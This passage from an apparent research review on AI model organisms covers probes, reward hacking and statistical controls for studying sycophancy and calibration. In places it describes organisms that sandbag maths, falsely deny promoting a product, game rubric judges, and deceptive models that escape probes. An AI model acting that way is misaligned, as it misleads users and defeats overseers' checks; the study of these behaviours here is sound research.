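The maths organism is harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of its bad maths in the conversation, which supports this. But treating every failure of a probe as a missing belief would make the probe impossible to refute. On 94% of new maths questions, Cooney and colleagues' versions of this organism reasoned about underperforming. An organism can apparently have a disposition that generalises well without representing that it has this disposition whenever someone asks.

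The new organism promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to those customers, but only 2% of the same denials when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. If a phrase-trained organism's sycophancy depends on a closing question, the probe's results could differ just as much with and without that question.

### Organisms that are too easy to read

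A probe can also succeed because narrow training leaves unusually obvious traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared 33 organisms with their base models, averaging the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the training. Adding this average difference to an organism's activations made the organism write text similar to its training data. For example, one trained on false facts about baking produced a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

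Researchers suspect that these organisms overfit, learning a constant bias towards whatever all their training examples share. The organisms were fine-tuned on texts, without a string-matching reward, but rewarding the same few phrases on every prompt could plausibly create a similar bias. A probe meant to detect sycophancy by comparing an organism with its base model might then pick up this bias instead. Testing the probe on unrelated text, such as recipes, would reveal the problem, since a sycophancy probe shouldn't find a difference there.

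Minder and colleagues could remove most of the bias by mixing unrelated text into the training data, though this sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to learn. Szablewski and colleagues found mixing much less dependable. They built 61 organisms with seven training methods and gave them harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted training so that most organisms showed it about equally often. They then made eight comparisons using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk harder to identify in two comparisons, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

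Organisms that behaved alike differed greatly in how easily their quirks could be read from their internals, and the ranking of training methods by this measure changed with the quirk and the base model. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on answers from other organisms or from prompted models. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms and 41.1% of the time in directly trained organisms. All of these models had about a billion parameters, and none learned from a string-matching reward. Still, the results make it risky to use how easily a probe finds a trait as a measure of how deeply the model has learned it.

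### When probes and transfer checks disagree

A probe is most useful when an organism has already passed a transfer check by endorsing false claims in new wordings or settings. If a vocabulary-balanced probe from the base model also responds to these endorsements, and ablating the probe's direction reduces them, the organism is probably using the same internal mechanism as ordinary sycophancy. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the organism is a good model of sycophancy than the transfer check alone.

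If the organism passes the transfer check but the probe finds nothing, the behavioural result should stand, because sycophancy depends on what a model endorses. The probe may have missed a different mechanism, or the organism may have come to accept the user's claims, in which case a lie probe could miss the sycophancy. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports a similar case, in which probes detected a deceptive model but missed an equally hostile one whose rationalisations lacked any internal conflict.

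A disagreement is more suspicious when the probe responds but the organism corrects users as soon as the wording changes. The probe is then most likely detecting the listed phrases or a general trace of training. If the result holds up against a word-count baseline, the phrase control and a rerun of the same text through the base model, the organism may have a disposition that appears only under certain conditions. Researchers could then look for the trigger, but they shouldn't call the model sycophantic until they find one that produces the behaviour.

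When the probe and the transfer check are both negative, the probe is further evidence against the trait only if it can detect sycophancy in that organism. If it also misses the flattery that the organism produces on instruction, its negative result adds nothing to the transfer result.

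## Controls that tie a result to the trait

Suppose an organism endorses false claims in new wordings, a careful probe supports the finding, and the organism's calibration is worse than the base model's. Sycophancy may have harmed its calibration. But the same training also changed the model's vocabulary and tone, and either could have done the harm. A rough formula separates the possibilities:

change in the outcome = (change in the trait × effect of the trait) + effect of everything else that training changed

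The formula is a simplification because it assumes the effects are additive. A manipulation check measures the change in the trait, and controls estimate the effect of everything else. With both, a researcher can work out the effect of the trait.

### Why the manipulation check comes first

If training barely changed the trait, the outcome will barely change either, however harmful the trait is. Suppose that going from never endorsing false claims to always endorsing them would raise a model's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10, which is a large effect. If an organism's endorsement rate rose from 12% to 14%, its ECE would rise by only 0.002. An ordinary study would not detect that change, and its null result would not show whether sycophancy harms calibration.

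A manipulation check can also mislead if its settings are wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then measured self-interest, or how often the model sought more resources or influence than its task needed. As a manipulation check, the models also answered new medical questions.

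| Harmful share of training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Fall in aligned answers on self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in aligned answers on self-interest, reasoning off (points) | 0 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

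When the 75% version reasoned before answering, its training looked as if it had failed. With reasoning off, it gave harmful advice 42% of the time. A study should therefore run the manipulation check in the same mode as the outcome test. This matters for Sahoo's study because Qwen3-8B also has a reasoning mode, and the study measured the model's confidence before the model had written anything.

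### Rewarding the words alone, or nothing at all

Learning to write "absolutely" and "exactly" might make a model overconfident whether or not it endorses false claims. To control for this, researchers can train a second model that is rewarded for the same words regardless of the user's claim. In Sahoo's data, every user was wrong, so the words and the endorsement of errors could rise together. Adding users who are right, and users with no opinion, weakens that link. Researchers can break it by rewarding a listed word only when the answer also names the correct fact, as in "You're right to ask, but it's Canberra". If this model's calibration suffers as much as the sycophantic model's, the words are enough to explain the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the control also gets some practice at being correct.

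Reinforcement learning can also change a model when the reward carries no information. To measure this, the researcher scores each group of answers as usual, then shuffles the scores within the group. The updates are as large as before, but no behaviour gets a higher reward on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

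One run with shuffled rewards isn't enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 training runs of one version of OLMo 2, all with random rewards on the same stored answers. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by only 4.5 points on average, but the best run finished at 80.0%. From a single run, a researcher could have concluded either that random rewards do nothing or that they greatly improve accuracy.

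### Distance, dose and seeds

A model trained on a shuffled reward isn't pushed in any consistent direction, so it may stay closer to the base model than the organism does. The organism's worse calibration might then reflect only how far it has moved from the base model. Researchers can control for this by saving checkpoints during training, measuring each one's KL divergence from the base model on the same prompts, and comparing checkpoints at similar distances. When Zhang and colleagues did this, models trained without validation-seeking users stayed within 3 percentage points of the base model's endorsement rate at every distance, so distance alone didn't explain why the rate rose in models trained with those users.

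Two models at the same distance can still have changed in different ways. Mohsin and colleagues found that their training mainly shifted the first token of the answer. Most of a phrase-trained model's distance might likewise come from its opening words, while another model at the same distance has changed its conclusions.

If sycophancy harms calibration, more sycophancy should do more harm. To test this, it's better to fix the amount of training and vary the share of prompts that use the real reward, with shuffled scores on the rest. Training for longer would also move the model further from the base model. Calibration should get worse as the endorsement rate rises, although Kaplan's results with reasoning on show that the endorsement rate may rise only when the share of prompts with the real reward is highest.

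A second way to vary the dose is to scale the organism's weight changes back towards zero. Wang and colleagues did this with an organism that had learned an age bias in medical questions. The bias kept its full strength at 80% of the original weight change and fell below the accepted level at 60%, while medical accuracy recovered towards the base model's. If scaling back restored a sycophantic model's calibration but left its endorsement rate unchanged, the loss of calibration would probably be due to some effect of training other than sycophancy.

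Results from single training runs can even put the doses in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues measured how much more often their models endorsed at-fault posters who had asked for honesty:

| Share of validation-seeking users | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% | +13.4 points | +6.4 points |
| 50% | +10.6 points | +20.9 points |

Judging by the first runs alone, training with more validation-seekers would seem to make a model less sycophantic. Sahoo trained each model once. Testing those models on more questions would measure them more precisely but wouldn't show whether another training run would give the same result.

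### Organisms built by independent methods

Every training method has side effects, and models trained by the same method with different random seeds may all share them. Different methods can also produce different internal changes, as Szablewski and colleagues found in model organisms that behaved alike. To test whether sycophancy worsens calibration, a researcher could train sycophantic models by reinforcement learning, preference training and supervised fine-tuning, each with its own data, and match their endorsement rates. If calibration worsened by a similar amount in all of them, sycophancy would be a much more likely cause than the side effects of any one method.

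### What to use instead of a word list

One alternative is a judge model with a rubric (a list of criteria), but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions with GRPO. One judge supplied the reward, and three stronger judges graded the same answers without influencing training. The researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

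In about a third of these errors, the judge credited something the answer had never stated. A sycophancy judge could make the same mistake with "That's a reasonable thought". Better judging also didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while those rating overall quality without it preferred the base model. A study should therefore measure sycophancy with a different judge and different instructions from those that supplied the reward.

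*Rubric Dropout* (2026) made this kind of reward harder to exploit by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. Leaving out words from a word list in the same way would probably spread the training over more words, but the model could still earn the reward without endorsing anything.

Mohsin and colleagues used a decomposed reward, which scores several components separately, including resisting pressure, following the evidence and being correct. Most of the components depend on the same entailment model, so an error by that model can distort several scores. On factual questions, two components use the same formula. The reward also compares each answer with the one the language model gives without pressure, so if that answer is wrong, the reward favors repeating the mistake.

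Nobody can simply read off what a learned reward model favours. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for hidden preferences in Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major reward model benchmark. A language model proposed features that might raise the score, and other models rewrote answers to add or remove one feature at a time. The reward model turned out to have several preferences that a separate judge did not share:

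- On questions about politics, it gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words.
- On questions about invented events, it favoured made-up details.
- When users shared a conspiracy theory, it favoured telling them that their vigilance showed responsible scepticism.

The reward model's preference for surface features also depended on the topic. It strongly favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. The researchers note that a language model trained on these scores may never learn some of the biases, because it rarely writes anything like triple-spaced text. The preference for praising conspiracy theorists' vigilance seems easier to learn, and it is close to sycophancy.

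In supervised and preference training, the model can learn anything the example answers share, such as their length or an apologetic tone, even though there is no scoring program to exploit. In the medical organisms that Wang, Bau and Wallace built, preference training preserved more medical accuracy than supervised fine-tuning for all three biases. Those organisms also learned to use bullet points from chat data mixed into their training.

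For a sycophancy organism, preference training on closely matched pairs of answers looks like the best starting point. Both answers can contain "you're right", have the same length and sound equally certain, so that they differ only in whether they endorse the user's claim. The researcher can also read the pairs before training, which isn't possible with answers the model writes during training.

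### The calibration study, redesigned

A new version of Sahoo's study could keep Qwen3-8B and 3,000 TriviaQA questions, limited to ones the base model can answer. The user would believe a wrong answer in a third of the prompts and the right answer in another third. The remaining prompts would suggest a wrong answer without presenting it as anyone's opinion. The wording would vary, and there would be no bonus for sounding certain.

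| Training arm | What training favours | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No training | Starting point |
| Shuffled reward | Nothing consistent | Effects of reinforcement learning itself |
| Words with correct answers | A listed word plus the correct answer | Effects of vocabulary |
| Original word list | Sahoo's agreement reward | What string matching teaches |
| Sycophancy, GRPO | Endorsing the user's belief, according to a judge | Main test |
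| Sycophancy, preference pairs | The same endorsements | Independent construction |

Both sycophancy arms reward the correct answer on prompts that contain no opinion, so they don't favour agreeing with every suggestion. Each trained arm needs at least five seeds. The main GRPO arm also needs versions in which only 25% or 50% of the prompts use the real reward. The shuffled arm, which redistributes the main arm's scores, serves as the 0% version.

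The base model tends to correct users, so its answers may rarely include an endorsement for GRPO to reinforce. Sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of four would help. Fine-tuning on endorsements would help more, but the control arms would need the same fine-tuning, which would make them partly sycophantic.

For the manipulation check, a judge from another model family labels answers to new questions, and a person checks a sample of the labels. The researchers set the pass mark in advance, because choosing it afterwards would make the check too easy to pass. They might require the endorsement of wrong beliefs to rise at least 30 percentage points above the shuffled arm in every seed, and the endorsement of suggestions without an opinion to rise by less than 10, though the numbers are a matter of judgement.

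The transfer checks cover answers without the listed words, new wordings, German prompts, "Are you sure?" challenges and feedback on weak poems. A vocabulary-balanced probe from the base model then scores each organism's answers twice, once using the organism's activations and once using the base model's.

The outcome is calibration on MMLU, measured with and without a user's stated belief in the prompt. Questions without a stated belief test for general damage to the model's confidence, while those with one can reveal sycophancy. Accuracy may also change, which can look like a change in calibration, so *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.

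All comparisons should use the same number of questions and bins, because the bias in ECE depends on both, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains. With 1,000 questions in 11 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance.

The six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. The researchers should name the main comparisons in advance: GRPO sycophancy against the shuffled reward, and GRPO sycophancy against words with correct answers. For the rest, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends analysing all the models together, pairing them by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

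### Whether 5,000 to 10,000 questions would be enough

The 95% intervals in Sahoo's paper allow a check on the estimate that detecting an ECE difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The intervals are about 0.05 wide at 1,000 questions, and a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be 2.8 times its standard error, the rule that Kaplan also uses. If the analysis treats the two models' results as independent:

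standard error of one ECE = 0.05 ÷ 3.92 = 0.0128

standard error of the difference = √(0.0128² + 0.0128²) = 0.018

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × 0.018 = 0.05

questions needed for 0.006 = 1,000 × (0.0505 ÷ 0.006)² ≈ 71,000

That is seven to fourteen times Sahoo's estimate, and MMLU's test set has only about 14,000 questions. Sahoo's alternative is a training signal strong enough to produce a difference of 0.02. That would also fail with 1,000 questions, because the smallest difference an unpaired analysis can detect at that size is about 0.05.

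Pairing could rescue the estimate. Both models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set affects both, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula, in which ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

When the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the required number of questions by 1 − ρ:

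| Correlation ρ | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71,000 |
| 0.5 | 35,000 |
| 0.8 | 14,000 |
| 0.86 | 10,000 |
| 0.93 | 5,000 |

So Sahoo's range requires a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.93, which is possible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a coding benchmark, with random variation between answers averaged out, pairing typically cut the standard error of a difference from 4% to between 1% and 2%. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.94, which here would require about 18,000 to 4,000 questions, respectively. But those figures are for accuracy, and pairing may cancel less shared error in ECE, because ECE sorts each model's answers into separate bins and takes absolute values.

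Sahoo's existing data could settle the matter without new training, using a paired bootstrap. This means repeatedly resampling the 1,000 questions, using the same sample for both models each time, and measuring how much the difference between the models varies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this method for graded scores. Sahoo instead calculated a separate interval for each model and used a permutation test that ignored the pairing.

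More questions can't make up for too few training runs. If ECE varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, detecting a difference of 0.006 would take about 11 runs per arm, even with unlimited questions. A more strongly sycophantic organism would help more than a huge test, because a larger effect can be detected with fewer questions and fewer runs.

### What each view predicts

The table lists predictions for a model trained on the original word list. Each prediction is relative to the base model unless the row lists another comparison.

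| Measurement | Only the words | The trait | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of listed words | Rises | Rises | Usually rises, but can fall in a damaged model |
| Endorsing users who are wrong | Little change | Rises | Rises with a lower threshold |
| Endorsing users who are right | Little change | Stays high | Rises with a lower threshold, may fall with damage |
| Endorsing the same wrong answer when nobody holds it | Little change | Little change | Rises if the model agrees with any suggestion |
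| Endorsement with the words banned | Little change | Still raised | Still raised with a lower threshold |
| New wordings and languages | Words may spread, endorsement doesn't | Endorsement spreads | Depends on apparent grading in a reward-seeker |
| Backing down and praising weak work | Little change | Both rise | Uneven, or incoherent after damage |
| Vocabulary-balanced probe | Little change | Shifts towards sycophancy | Stronger agreement signal for all users |
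| General ability and coherence | Little change | Little change | Falls with damage |
| Calibration against the words-with-correct-answers arm | About the same | Follows the endorsement rate, if sycophancy affects calibration | May differ without following the endorsement rate |

If the base model usually endorses the claim after writing "you're right", a model that learns only to write those words will also endorse the claim more often on the training prompts. In that case, the row with the words banned is the most informative.

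### How much a study can claim

Claims about a string-matching organism range from what the training log shows to a statement about cause:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| The reward rose | Average reward before and after training |
| Training taught the model the listed words | A higher word count than in the shuffled arm, across several seeds |
| The model endorses more false claims on its training task | Labels from an independent judge, checked by hand |
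| The model became more sycophantic | Matched prompts, endorsement without the listed words, and a change in at least one untrained behaviour |
| The reward changed the outcome | A difference from the shuffled arm across seeds and at equal distance from the base model |
| The trait caused the effect | All of the above, no similar effect from the words alone, an outcome that follows the endorsement rate across doses, and agreement between independently built organisms |

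A study can show that a reward changed the outcome without showing any change in sycophancy. Sahoo's paper doesn't report the reward, so it doesn't establish even the first claim in the table.

To claim that sycophancy has no important effect, a study also needs a successful manipulation check and a limit on how large an effect it could have missed. For that limit, Kaplan uses the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Sahoo's comparison with the base model, an unpaired calculation gives a range of about ±0.04. Without a sycophancy rate, that range applies only to the effect of this particular training on MMLU calibration.
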